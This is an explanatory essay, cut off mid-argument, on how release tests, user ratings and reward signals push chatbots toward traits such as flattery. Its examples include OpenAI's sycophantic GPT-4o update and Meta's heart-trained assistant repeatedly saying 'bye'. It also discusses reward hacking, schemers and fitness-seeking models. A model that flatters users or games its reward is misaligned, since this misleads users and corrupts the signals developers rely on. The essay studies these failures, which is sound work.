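# How A/B Tests, User Ratings and Retention Metrics Shape Chatbot Personality

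## How a chatbot version is trained, tested and released

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. Companies revise these models often, usually without changing the product's name, so someone using ChatGPT in May may be talking to a different version than in March. For each revision, a company usually has more than one candidate version, or *variant*, and must choose which to release. Users influence that choice, mostly without noticing. The company collects feedback by recording their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies they prefer, whether they send another message, and whether they return the next day.

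Those records affect a chatbot's manner as well as its competence. *Model personality* means the stable, observable part of that manner: tone, warmth, agreement, humour, candour, and readiness to refuse a request or end a conversation. The term implies nothing about feelings or an inner self. Anyone can compare the personalities of two variants by sending both the same two hundred messages and counting how often each one praises the sender's idea, corrects a false assumption or declines to help. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the phrase "default personality" in much the same sense. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025, and conceded that a single default could not capture every preference. With that many users, even a slight change to the default affects a very large number of conversations.

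### Training a candidate

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the fuller public accounts of how a revision comes about. The company published it on 2 May 2025, days after withdrawing an update that had made its model GPT-4o flatter people. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2025) likened it to the postmortem that engineers write after an outage, but for "an AI personality bug". By then, GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for about a year, and OpenAI had released five major updates to it, whose stated aims included personality and helpfulness.

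An update starts from a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Given a question, it may answer or may continue with more questions, since both are plausible continuations. *Post-training* is the later training that gives the model its manner and rules of conduct. At OpenAI, it begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which engineers show the model a broad set of ideal responses written by people and existing models. They adjust the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make similar responses more likely.

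The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model produces several responses to each of a great many prompts, a scoring system rates them, and the training program changes the weights to make highly rated responses more likely. The advantage of this method is that developers don't have to write ideal answers, though they must decide what earns a high score. OpenAI combines several scores, which it calls reward signals. They cover whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, and whether users like it. People cannot rate every response that training produces, so for judgements of taste developers commonly train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts which responses people will favour, and use its predictions as the score.

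According to OpenAI, a model's final behaviour depends on which signals are used in training and how they are weighted relative to each other, and every signal "has its quirks". An invented example with two signals, correctness and user approval, each scored from 0 to 1, shows the effect of weighting. Someone shares a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.9 for correctness and 0.4 for approval, while an admiring reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If correctness counts for 80% of the total, the frank reply wins by 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the admiring reply wins by 0.75 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards admiration even though no one has instructed it to flatter.

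An update also combines many small changes. Teams test each change separately and then merge them into one model, which can behave in ways that none of the changes produced on its own. OpenAI came to suspect that this happened with its April 2025 update.

### Checks before release

The candidate then goes through a series of reviews. *Offline evaluations* use fixed datasets, without live users, and cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI treats the results as a proxy, or measurable substitute, for how useful the model will be to the public. Differences between a proxy and what it stands for repeatedly cause problems in this field.

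Experienced staff also talk to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The testers know the Model Spec well, but they also rely on judgement and taste to notice what automated scores and live tests might miss.

Safety evaluations test whether the model meets the company's standards on harm, including how it answers questions about suicide or health. A model that may be among the most capable faces additional tests for severe dangers, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and *red teaming*, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke bad behaviour. The newsletter Interconnects estimated that all this gives a company on the order of hundreds of signals to consider before a release.

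In early 2025, the only checks that could block a launch at OpenAI were safety evaluations, which the company described as mostly concerned with direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but used the results more to track overall progress than to stop a release. The release process had no dedicated evaluation for sycophancy, meaning agreement, praise or validation beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. OpenAI was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the process. Vibe checks could raise doubts but did not decide whether a model launched. Some expert testers felt that the April 2025 model was slightly off, and the company launched it because its other results were good.

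Helping a would-be attacker could block a candidate version's release, but there was no comparable check for telling ordinary users what they wanted to hear. The company has since promised to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### The live test

If a variant looks promising after these checks, the developer runs an *A/B test* with a small number of real users, randomly assigning each to the new variant (the test group) or the current one (the control group). *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how the team behind GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, does this. The team draws a small random sample of eligible users, splits it equally between the candidate and the model in production, and specifies before each experiment which metrics it hopes to improve.

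Randomly assigning users to the two variants over the same days makes the groups alike on average in every respect except the variant they use. If a company offered the new variant to volunteers instead, it would be comparing enthusiasts with everybody else. If it compared this week's users with last week's, it could mistake the effect of a school holiday for an improvement in the chatbot.

Suppose a company enrols 20,000 people, 10,000 in each group, and counts how many return the next day. That share is next-day *retention*. In the control group 4,000 people return, or 40%. In the test group 4,200 do, or 42%. The difference is 2 percentage points. The *lift* expresses the difference as a percentage of the control group's figure:

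lift = 100 × (42 − 40) / 40 = 5%

Part of the gap could be luck, since a different random split would have put different people in each group. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary between splits. Here it is the square root of (0.40 × 0.60 / 10,000 + 0.42 × 0.58 / 10,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the 2-point gap gives a 95% *confidence interval* of roughly 0.6 to 3.4 points. If the company repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true difference. This interval excludes zero, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation. With the same percentages but only 1,000 people per group, the interval would run from about −2.3 to +6.3 points, and the company could not confidently say which variant was better at bringing people back.

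Real tests can look much like the smaller one. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, report a series of A/B tests on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, with next-day retention as the main metric. In the first test, the winning variant had a measured lift of 5.91% with a standard error of 5.00%, which puts the 95% interval at about −4% to +16%. Slingshot adopted it anyway because its rule was to choose the variant with the largest positive lift among those that passed its safety checks, whether or not the interval excluded zero.

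Those checks are *guardrail metrics*, measures that must not get worse however well a variant does on the main metric. In one round, a variant designed to give brief replies had an acceptable retention result, but an automated check flagged 13.78% of its messages as sycophantic, compared with 2.72% for the control. Zhu and colleagues therefore excluded the variant, which they would have had no reason to do based on retention alone.

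In its live test, OpenAI collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down totals, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. The company can use a confidence interval to judge how far to trust a rise in any of these, but not to determine why it happened. People may return to a chatbot because its answers improved or because it began to praise them.

### Two routes from users to personality

User data thus enters the process at two points, early and late, and it works differently at each.

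On the *training route*, a user's thumbs-up joins a dataset that informs a reward signal, and reinforcement learning changes the model's weights to increase that reward. OpenAI's April 2025 update included a new reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

On the *selection route*, the company shows finished variants to users, compares the results and releases one. The model learns nothing from these users, and the test does not change the winner's weights, but it does affect which chatbot the public gets. If the company chooses by the same metric every time, traits that happen to go with a high score can accumulate from release to release, much as a breeder changes a line of dogs without altering any individual dog.

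Ash is an unusually simple case because Slingshot changed only the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation, and left the model's weights alone. In each cycle, AI agents studied recent conversations and drafted new prompts, clinicians reviewed the drafts, and Slingshot tested up to three drafts against the current prompt for about 48 hours. The software assigned variants by user ID, so each person kept the same one for the whole cycle, and it reassigned everyone for the next. Over eight cycles, Zhu and colleagues used return visits to choose among the eligible prompts. The prompts they promoted included changes labeled "Honest over agreeable" and "Distinctive writing voice", which are personality changes by any reasonable definition.

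Developers often use live test results to decide what to train for next. In an early live test of the new GitHub Copilot model, programmers accepted fewer suggestions. The test itself didn't change the model's weights, but the team responded with further training aimed at that weakness.

The selection route is a hidden influence on personality only in that companies seldom describe it as training. They present it as product development, and a written policy on model behaviour, along with the review that enforces it, may not cover it. The testing itself is disclosed. OpenAI listed A/B tests among its release checks on a public page, and it later bought Statsig, a company whose software runs such tests. The announcement, *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, says the platform has "already played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly".

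OpenAI's policy is its *Model Spec* (2025). The October 2025 version, in a section headed "No other objectives", forbids the assistant to adopt goals of its own, such as revenue for OpenAI. Elsewhere it tells the assistant not to agree to everything "like a sycophant". Both rules apply to the model's behavior, not to the choice of which variant to release. A variant could follow the first rule exactly, with no aim of keeping anyone talking, and still be released because people talked to it for longer.

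OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the section more broadly, as a commitment about the company's own intention to optimize responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Read that way, it arguably covers the choice between variants too. The word "non-beneficial" makes the commitment hard to apply, because somebody has to judge whether a given rise in usage did people any good, and that can't be determined from the usage figure. OpenAI also calls the Spec "an interface, not an implementation", meaning that it describes the behaviour the company wants and not every step that produces it.

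Reviewers can still apply the written policy to selection by testing the finished variant against it, which can catch an unwanted trait however it arose. OpenAI has more ways to do this now than it did in early 2025. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests of how well models follow the Model Spec, which covers personality and style among other subjects. The company also has separate assessments for sycophancy.

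Such tests need a written standard, but the standard now says less about the chatbot's manner. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganized the document around five values on 29 October 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that the new version drops most of the style rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that the cuts also removed guidance on kindness, curiosity and love of humanity, which he does not consider matters of style. Where the document no longer prescribes a manner, reward signals and release tests can shape it more.

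## How choosing between versions changes behaviour

A release test can change a chatbot's manner even if nobody on the team has a preference about it. Suppose a company builds five variants, all meant to be better at planning holidays, that by accident also differ a little in how much they flatter people. If flattery brings a few more users back the next day, and the company releases the variant with the best next-day retention, that variant will on average flatter more than one picked at random.

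Versions of a chatbot can easily differ in personality by accident. The Decoder's *Why GPT-4o's "personality" can't be recreated* reports that, according to an OpenAI developer known as Roon, a model's personality can shift with every training run, even on the same data, because training has random elements. Deliberate changes to training add further variation.

### The expected shift from one choice

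A short formula gives the average size of the effect:

expected shift = r × s × m(N)

Here r is the correlation between the trait and the metric across variants, and s is the trait's standard deviation, a measure of how much the variants typically differ in it. The last term, m(N), is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

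To derive the formula, we put the metric on a scale where the average variant scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The best of N variants then scores m(N) on average. If trait and metric follow a joint normal distribution, a variant one standard deviation above average on the metric is, on average, r standard deviations above average on the trait. The winner is therefore, on average, r × m(N) standard deviations above average on the trait, and multiplying by s converts this into the trait's own units. Animal breeders use a formula of the same form to predict how one trait will change when they breed for another.

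| Variants (N) | Expected best score, m(N) | Shift in the trait if r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 standard deviations |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 |

With five variants and a correlation of 0.4 between flattery and retention, the expected shift is 0.47 standard deviations. If the variants give unearned praise in 5% of replies on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the winner's expected rate is about 5.9%. That figure is an average over many such choices, and in roughly three out of ten the winner would flatter less than the average variant. The shift also scales with s, so it is small when the five variants have similar rates of flattery.

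The formula assumes independent variants, joint normality and a metric free of noise. Noise in a real test multiplies the shift by the square root of the metric's reliability, which is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences between variants. If the true lifts have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the measurement errors have one of 4 points, the variances are 4 and 16, the reliability is 4/20 = 0.2, and the shift falls from 0.47 to 0.21. Errors of that size are realistic for a small company, and Slingshot's error in the first test of Ash was slightly larger. A company with a hundred times as many test users would cut the error tenfold, to 0.4 points, and its shift would be 0.46. Noise therefore reduces the shift least for the most popular chatbots, whose manner affects the most people.

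In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove an exact result that does not assume normality. They analyse best-of-N sampling, in which a program generates N responses to a prompt, scores each with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. The expected shift in any bounded trait equals N times the covariance, across the model's possible responses, between the trait and U^(N−1), where U is a response's rank by reward, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. The same algebra works for independent variants ranked by a release metric, and under normality it reduces to the formula above.

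A yes-or-no trait makes the result easy to check by hand. Suppose half of all candidate variants are flatterers, and a flatterer beats a plain-spoken variant in 60% of tests. If two candidates are picked at random, there is a 50% chance that exactly one is a flatterer. The winner is therefore a flatterer 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a candidate picked at random.

The exact result also shows where the simple formula can fail. When N is large, the term U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the very top scorers, so almost only they affect the result. Flattery might lower retention for most variants but still be common among the few that do best. The correlation between flattery and retention would then be negative, but choosing among many variants would still increase flattery.

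Shapira and colleagues tested whether selection makes answers more or less sycophantic, using questions in which the user had signalled a mistaken belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then used best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N answers and the one with the highest reward score is kept. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher and less sycophantic where correction did, although the model's weights never changed. The researchers selected responses by reward score, not product versions by user behaviour, so the results support the mathematics but don't show how large the effect is in a live test.

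### From one release to several

A company rarely starts afresh after a release. If it builds its next five variants from the winner, their levels of flattery will vary around the winner's, and the next choice will add to the shift. After five releases, the expected total shift is 5 × 0.47, or about 2.3 standard deviations. In the example, unearned praise would rise from 5% of replies to about 9.7%. This calculation assumes that each new set of candidates varies as much as the last and that the correlation stays at 0.4.

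The gain shrinks if the variation among candidates does. If their spread halves with each release, the total gain after five releases is only 0.9 standard deviations. The gain also depends on building each round's candidates from the previous winner. A company that tested 25 variants from one fixed pool and released the best would expect a shift of 0.79 standard deviations, about a third of what five successive rounds of five produce. Selection can't increase a trait that every candidate shares, however much users like it.

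The correlation may not last either, since people might enjoy a little praise but tire of a lot. If it falls from 0.4 to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and finally zero over the five releases, the total shift is about 1.2 standard deviations. If it then turns negative, selection on the same metric starts to favour less flattering variants. Selection therefore tends to move a trait towards the level at which more of it no longer raises the metric, and there is no general reason to expect that level to be best for users.

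Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement. Between the first version and the last, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share containing emoji more than tripled. Emoji use spiked in versions 11 and 12. Version 11 did very well in its live test, but version 12 did badly enough that staff changed the annotation guidelines and training data, after which emoji use fell.

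This looks like the drift the formula predicts, followed by a correlation that stopped holding. But the record can't show how much of the drift came from selection, because Meta also trained the models on rewards related to engagement, and its staff tracked traits such as preachiness and tried to correct them. Emoji may not have been the main problem with version 12, since Nie and colleagues mostly blame training that overfitted the reward model.

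### Whether selection is too weak to matter

One objection is that release decisions carry too little information to shape anything as complicated as a personality. Choosing one of N variants conveys at most log2 N bits, or 1 bit for two variants and 2.3 for five. Five rounds of five variants come to less than 12 bits, about the size of one and a half characters of plain text. A predictable decision conveys even less. Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after its public launch had positive lifts, and a yes-or-no outcome with those odds carries only about 0.54 bits on average.

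Training can convey far more information about users' preferences to a chatbot than choosing between versions can. Like a choice between two versions, a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down carries at most 1 bit, but a company can collect millions of ratings, and gradient methods turn them into separate adjustments to billions of weights. Training is therefore the first place to look for the source of most of a chatbot's personality.

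Still, the limit is on how much detail selection can specify, and shifting one broad trait takes very little information. Shifting a normal distribution by 0.47 standard deviations takes about 0.16 bits of relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. That is a small part of the 2.3 bits available when choosing among five variants. A handful of release decisions could therefore make a chatbot that already flatters people do so more often, but could not teach it an elaborate scheme for keeping people talking.

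Repeated tests increase this shift, and companies test often. Meta, for example, ran live tests for every model update and for promising changes to the training method. Many such tests compare one candidate with the current version and keep the current version if the candidate loses. If half of all candidates would raise the metric, the expected shift per test is 0.40 × r × s, where s is now the standard deviation of the difference between candidate and current version. With a correlation of 0.4, the shift averages 0.16 standard deviations per test, including tests in which the current version stays. Ten tests would give a shift of 1.6 standard deviations, again assuming that the variation and correlation do not shrink.

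A release test can also pick up effects that no reward model measures. Nie and colleagues call engagement metrics "inherently non-differentiable" because developers have no formula connecting the model's weights to people's return visits, and so can't adjust the weights directly to increase them. Developers train reward models as substitutes, but these score a reply immediately, while a live test can record whether the person opens the app the next morning. The two methods gave conflicting results for Version 12. The reward model trained on user traffic scored Version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%, but in the live test, total engagement among active users fell by 2.9%.

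In that case the live test revealed a fault in the training reward, which is a good reason to run live tests. But detecting effects that the training reward misses also carries a risk, because a chatbot habit that brings people back can win a release test even if no reward model has ever given it a high score.

The most persuasive reply is that the bit count omits what staff learn from the results and how they use them. Meta compared two reinforcement learning methods in a live test, starting from the same model and data. One of them, GRPO, raised engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the chatbot, by 1.52%, and the team switched to it. Another test found that training on conversations with the latest model, rather than older ones, raised engagement among active users by 10.6%. Each test decided between two options, so its result carried at most 1 bit. But staff then use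 the winning method in later training runs, where gradient descent makes changes far more detailed than the choice itself. They can also read conversations and the full table of results, form a theory of what wins, and build more of it. However, they can also notice an unwanted trait and train against it, as Meta's staff did with emoji.

A single decision can also matter if training has already produced an unusual candidate. OpenAI's decision to launch the April 2025 update conveyed at most one bit of information, but it released a sycophantic model to the public. The objection is therefore sound for an occasional test between near-identical variants with few users, but much less convincing for a company that tests constantly and builds on the winning versions.

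### Incentives that selection can reveal

A metric can improve because the chatbot serves its users better or because the users change. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied the second possibility, before chatbots were common, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own input data. Their main example is a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. It can score higher by learning what readers like, but also by making their tastes more uniform or driving away readers who are hard to predict.

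Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that is present and one that a learner will act on. An incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score, and *hidden* from a learner that wouldn't pick up that behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training. For instance, a recommender trained only on the next click gets no credit for how its choices affect readers over a month. They worry that a seemingly harmless change to training can reveal such an incentive to the learner, even if the metric stays the same.

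A simple demonstration uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its past self. Cooperating costs the agent half a point now and earns it a full point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, while one that always defects averages −0.5. The training method optimises only the current round's reward, so the intended result is defection, which ordinary training almost always produced.

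The researchers then added *population-based training*. Many learners trained in parallel, and at regular intervals a program overwrote the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20%, then randomly varied the learners' training settings. The score was the reward in the last round of each interval. With large populations and short intervals, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each still trained only on immediate reward. Short intervals let the program select more often. Large populations were more likely to contain a rare, successful cooperator, whose copies then spread.

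Cooperation appeared even when the program selected after every round, so a longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that correlation also contributes, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round and is now receiving the reward for it. Release tests share this property because they favour the variant with the better outcome, whatever caused it.

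A second experiment simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and how well they liked it affected how often that type of reader returned. The researchers trained 20 recommenders in parallel, with and without selection for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but they also changed readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. The simulation assumed that readers respond to what they are shown, so the experiment shows what selection adds but is not evidence of how real readers behave.

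Similarly, chatbot post-training scores individual replies, while the release decision compares what users do over days. A variant that leaves people more dependent on it, or puts off those who dislike flattery, may have an advantage in the release decision that it didn't have in training. The mix of users can affect Meta's measure of engagement depth, which averages only over people who chatted at all. If five users send 2 messages each and five send 20, the average is 11. If the five light users leave, the average rises 82% to 20, though nobody is chatting more. Meta's measure of breadth would fall, which is a good reason to report both, as Nie and colleagues do.

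How much of this applies to chatbots is uncertain. The population-based experiments used up to 1,000 very simple learners and many rapid rounds of selection, and the effect depended on both. A chatbot company compares a few complicated variants over several days. The experiments show that selection can bring out an incentive that training had kept hidden, but not how often release tests do so.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates learners through copies of the environment so that each inherits the consequences of another's behaviour. It brought the unwanted behaviour close to its normal level in the simple tests. It didn't work in the news simulation, probably because the copies had diverged and called for different behaviour. A chatbot company could imitate it by moving users to a different variant every day. Much of the benefit of fostering dependence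 would then go to other variants, but the company could no longer tell which variant had brought a user back, which is what a retention test is meant to measure. Slingshot's practice of reassigning Ash's users after each cycle is a partial compromise, because a variant could benefit from habits formed within two days but not from those that took weeks.

### Selection without a motive

Each learner in the prisoner's dilemma experiment had a policy with one adjustable number, its probability of defecting. The learners could not represent the future, yet selection produced learners that gave up points now for more points later. Similarly, the selection formula has no term for what a variant wants. A chatbot can flatter people because flattering variants won the release tests and the company chose one of them. Saying that it flatters people in order to bring them back is a further claim about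 what happens inside the model, and needs separate evidence.

The behavioural selection model is a theory of where AI systems' motivations come from. It treats a model's behaviour as the combined result of many *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside the model that make some actions more likely. "Motivation" here is shorthand for a pattern that favours actions the model predicts will lead to a certain outcome. A pattern gains influence if the actions it causes lead the training algorithm, or developers choosing what to release, to keep it. Those actions affect ratings and test results, which affect how much influence the pattern has over the released model.

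Several different motivations can do equally well under such selection. A *fitness-seeker* aims at being selected, or at something closely tied to it, such as reward. A *schemer* has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training because being released would help it reach that goal. A *kludge* is a patchwork of narrow drives and habits that together score highly. For a chatbot, these might include praising people's writing and ending each reply with a question. All three could produce the same flattery in an A/B test, so the result can't be used to tell which one is present.

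More varied training makes a model more likely to develop a general aim than a patchwork of habits. A patchwork is enough when training involves only a few kinds of reward, but it copes badly with unfamiliar situations, where a model with a general aim could work out what would score well. Release tests alone give little reason to expect a general aim. They provide only a few bits of information at a time and choose among variants that training has already produced, so they are much better suited to spreading an existing habit than to building a new goal. Ash's release tests chose only between system prompts, so they could not have built a new goal into the model's weights.

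If developers check for undesirable motives before release and reject the variants that show them, they select for good motives but also for undesirable ones that the checks miss. The theory also has acknowledged gaps. It barely covers what happens when a model reflects on its own goals or picks up new ones through memory after release, and it may predict poorly if the order of events in training has a lasting effect.

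Researchers could test whether a chatbot flatters users to bring them back. They could tell it, credibly, that a user's account will close that night, and compare its replies with those it gives to the same messages from someone who can return. If the flattery is only a habit, it should continue. If it fell sharply, that would be some evidence of the motive. The difference matters to developers because they can train away a habit and expect the rest of the model's manner to stay much the same, whereas a model that aims at return visits might replace flattery with another method, such as holding back part of an answer until the next day.

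## Thumbs, hearts and preference votes as training reward

User ratings used as a training reward can shape a chatbot's manner more directly than a release test does. OpenAI used thumbs ratings this way in its April 2025 update, but Meta has published a more detailed account of the method. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of its assistant, Meta AI, to attract heart reactions and then tested them on live users.

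### From a heart to a reward

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. Meta chose hearts as a training reward because they are clearly positive, plentiful enough and associated with retention. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a user hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, after adjusting for how much the user had used the chatbot that first day. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5%.

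People who already like a chatbot are probably more likely both to heart its replies and to come back, so the link between hearts and returning may not be causal. An increase of ten percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts, which is 0.1% of messages. Even if the link were causal, raising hearts by 28%, to 0.128% of messages, would increase the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

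To turn hearts into a reward, Meta first built a training set of a million examples. Each contains a reply, the conversation before it and a label showing whether the reply received a heart. Hearted replies make up 10% of the set, compared with 0.1% in natural use, because a model trained on the natural mix could be right 99.9% of the time by always predicting no heart. At the natural rate, collecting the set's 100,000 hearts takes roughly 100 million messages.

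Engineers then trained a reward model to predict the probability that a reply would get a heart. On later conversations it had not seen, the model scored a randomly chosen hearted reply above a randomly chosen unhearted one about 85% of the time.

Finally, they used these predictions as a reward to train a much larger chat model, which generated four replies to each prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one. A penalty kept the model from straying too far from its starting point. A run took about 10,000 steps of 128 examples each, or more than a million choices between replies.

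Meta also used two other reward models. One predicted which replies paid annotators would find helpful, and the other penalised unsafe replies. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. Hearts had a weight of 0 in a baseline candidate, 0.1 in a moderate one and 0.3, the same as safety, in an aggressive one.

### What changed besides the hearts

Meta randomly assigned users to the three candidates, and each group sent at least a million prompts.

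| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

An increase of 28% means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The moderate candidate's gain only just reached statistical significance.

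The researchers read the replies and found a more positive, "bubbly" tone with more exclamation marks, though average length barely changed. Both heart-trained candidates asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and said goodbye more. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish, the aggressive candidate said "bye" turn after turn.

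This is *reward hacking*, which means raising a score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people often use a heart to close a conversation they have enjoyed. The reward model learned to score farewells highly, although users had enjoyed the conversation that came before them, so training produced more farewells. Rewarding further messages instead of hearts would probably have made the chatbot say goodbye less and ask more questions that keep people typing. The choice of signal therefore matters a great deal, even among signals that all seem to measure satisfaction.

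Han and colleagues write in the paper's introduction that the gain in hearts came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous. They report that helpfulness fell by 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the score's zero point is arbitrary. The differences between scores are easier to interpret, because Meta trained the helpfulness score with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard formula in which the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one reply to the other. The aggressive candidate scored 0.25 below the baseline, which corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. For the moderate candidate, the figure is 52%. These losses are real but not dramatic, and most users would be more likely to notice the premature goodbyes.

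Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which are also the uses where people give the most hearts. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the team concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. It also tended to give low scores to refusals, including appropriate ones, because people rarely heart a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the data helped only slightly, so Meta relied on the safety reward to compensate. Hearts therefore reward personality much more than competence. Although the reward comes mostly from emotional conversations, the retrained model is also used for practical tasks such as spreadsheets.

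Han and colleagues suggest using the same reward model to decide which versions to release. They ran ten earlier versions of the chatbot on 10,000 fixed prompts and compared each version's average predicted heart rate with the change in hearts Meta had measured in live testing. The correlation was 0.95. Meta could therefore block a version before users saw it if the model predicted fewer hearts, provided that Meta also checked helpfulness, factuality and safety.

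The proviso matters because the aggressive candidate had the highest predicted heart rate of the three, so a release check based only on that rate would have approved it despite its goodbyes. None of the ten earlier versions had been trained to raise the heart score, and a score that works well on such versions can fail on one that has learned to exploit it. Using the same reward model for training and release decisions also removes a safeguard, because a fault in the model would distort both in the same direction.

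### Who clicks, and when

A rating depends on the quality of the reply, what the user came for and how far the conversation has gone. In their work on Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues trained reward models to predict user signals: another message within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. They found four biases that make such models easy to hack.

With *delayed feedback*, people often leave a clarifying question unrated, even a useful one, and save their thumbs-up for the final answer. A reward model trained on thumbs then scores wordy replies higher than clarifying questions. Someone who asks about a dispute with a landlord may get a page of general advice when the chatbot should first have asked which country they live in.

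*Ending bias* is users' tendency to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the reward model learns to favour pleasantries and flattery. Nie and colleagues see this as the same problem that produced ChatGPT's sycophancy. The goodbyes in the heart experiment fit the same pattern, although the product and button were different, so hearts themselves are unlikely to be the cause.

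*Uneven ratios* occur when some uses of a chatbot get a larger share of positive ratings than others. Suppose 90% of ratings in romantic role-play are positive, but only 50% in image generation. A reward model can then predict many ratings correctly from the activity alone. This helps little in training, where all the candidate replies answer the same message, and it could do harm if a reply can score higher by steering the conversation towards romance.

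*Confounding context* is a similar problem. A user who has been delighted for ten messages will probably like the eleventh, so the reward models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier turns and too little to the latest reply.

A reward model can look more accurate than it is when one label is more common than the other or when the context helps predict the label. The 85% figure for hearts comes from comparing replies in different conversations, so some of that accuracy may reflect cheerful users and popular topics. Han and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to rank replies from separate yes-or-no labels. They took a public dataset of paired replies, kept one at random from each pair, and labelled it by whether annotators had preferred it. The resulting reward model was only 3% less accurate than one trained on full pairs. But choosing replies at random makes both labels equally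 likely in every conversation, so the context doesn't help predict the label, whereas with real hearts it can. The correlation of 0.95 is better evidence that the heart model responds to the replies themselves, since all ten versions answered the same prompts.

The two Meta teams drew different conclusions. Han and colleagues trained directly on predicted hearts and limited the side effects by adjusting the weight of that reward. Nie and colleagues decided that user signals were unsuitable as a direct reward. They kept only the predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether the user would send another message, and used these as extra scores when ranking sample replies for later fine-tuning. Users' clicks still have some influence under this method, but the model has much less opportunity to find replies that exploit the score.

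### Why training can amplify a taste for agreement

These biases explain the goodbyes better than they explain why chatbots agree with mistaken users. The most useful theory of that agreement comes from Shapira and colleagues, whose result on choosing the best of N replies has a matching result for training.

The theorem applies to training that maximises reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability of giving a reply is its original probability multiplied by e^(βr), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. The reply's reward is r, and β measures how strongly training favours high-reward replies. According to the theorem, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and e^(βr) across the starting model's replies, divided by the average of e^(βr). Training therefore makes a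 model more agreeable if agreeable replies are over-represented among those with high rewards.

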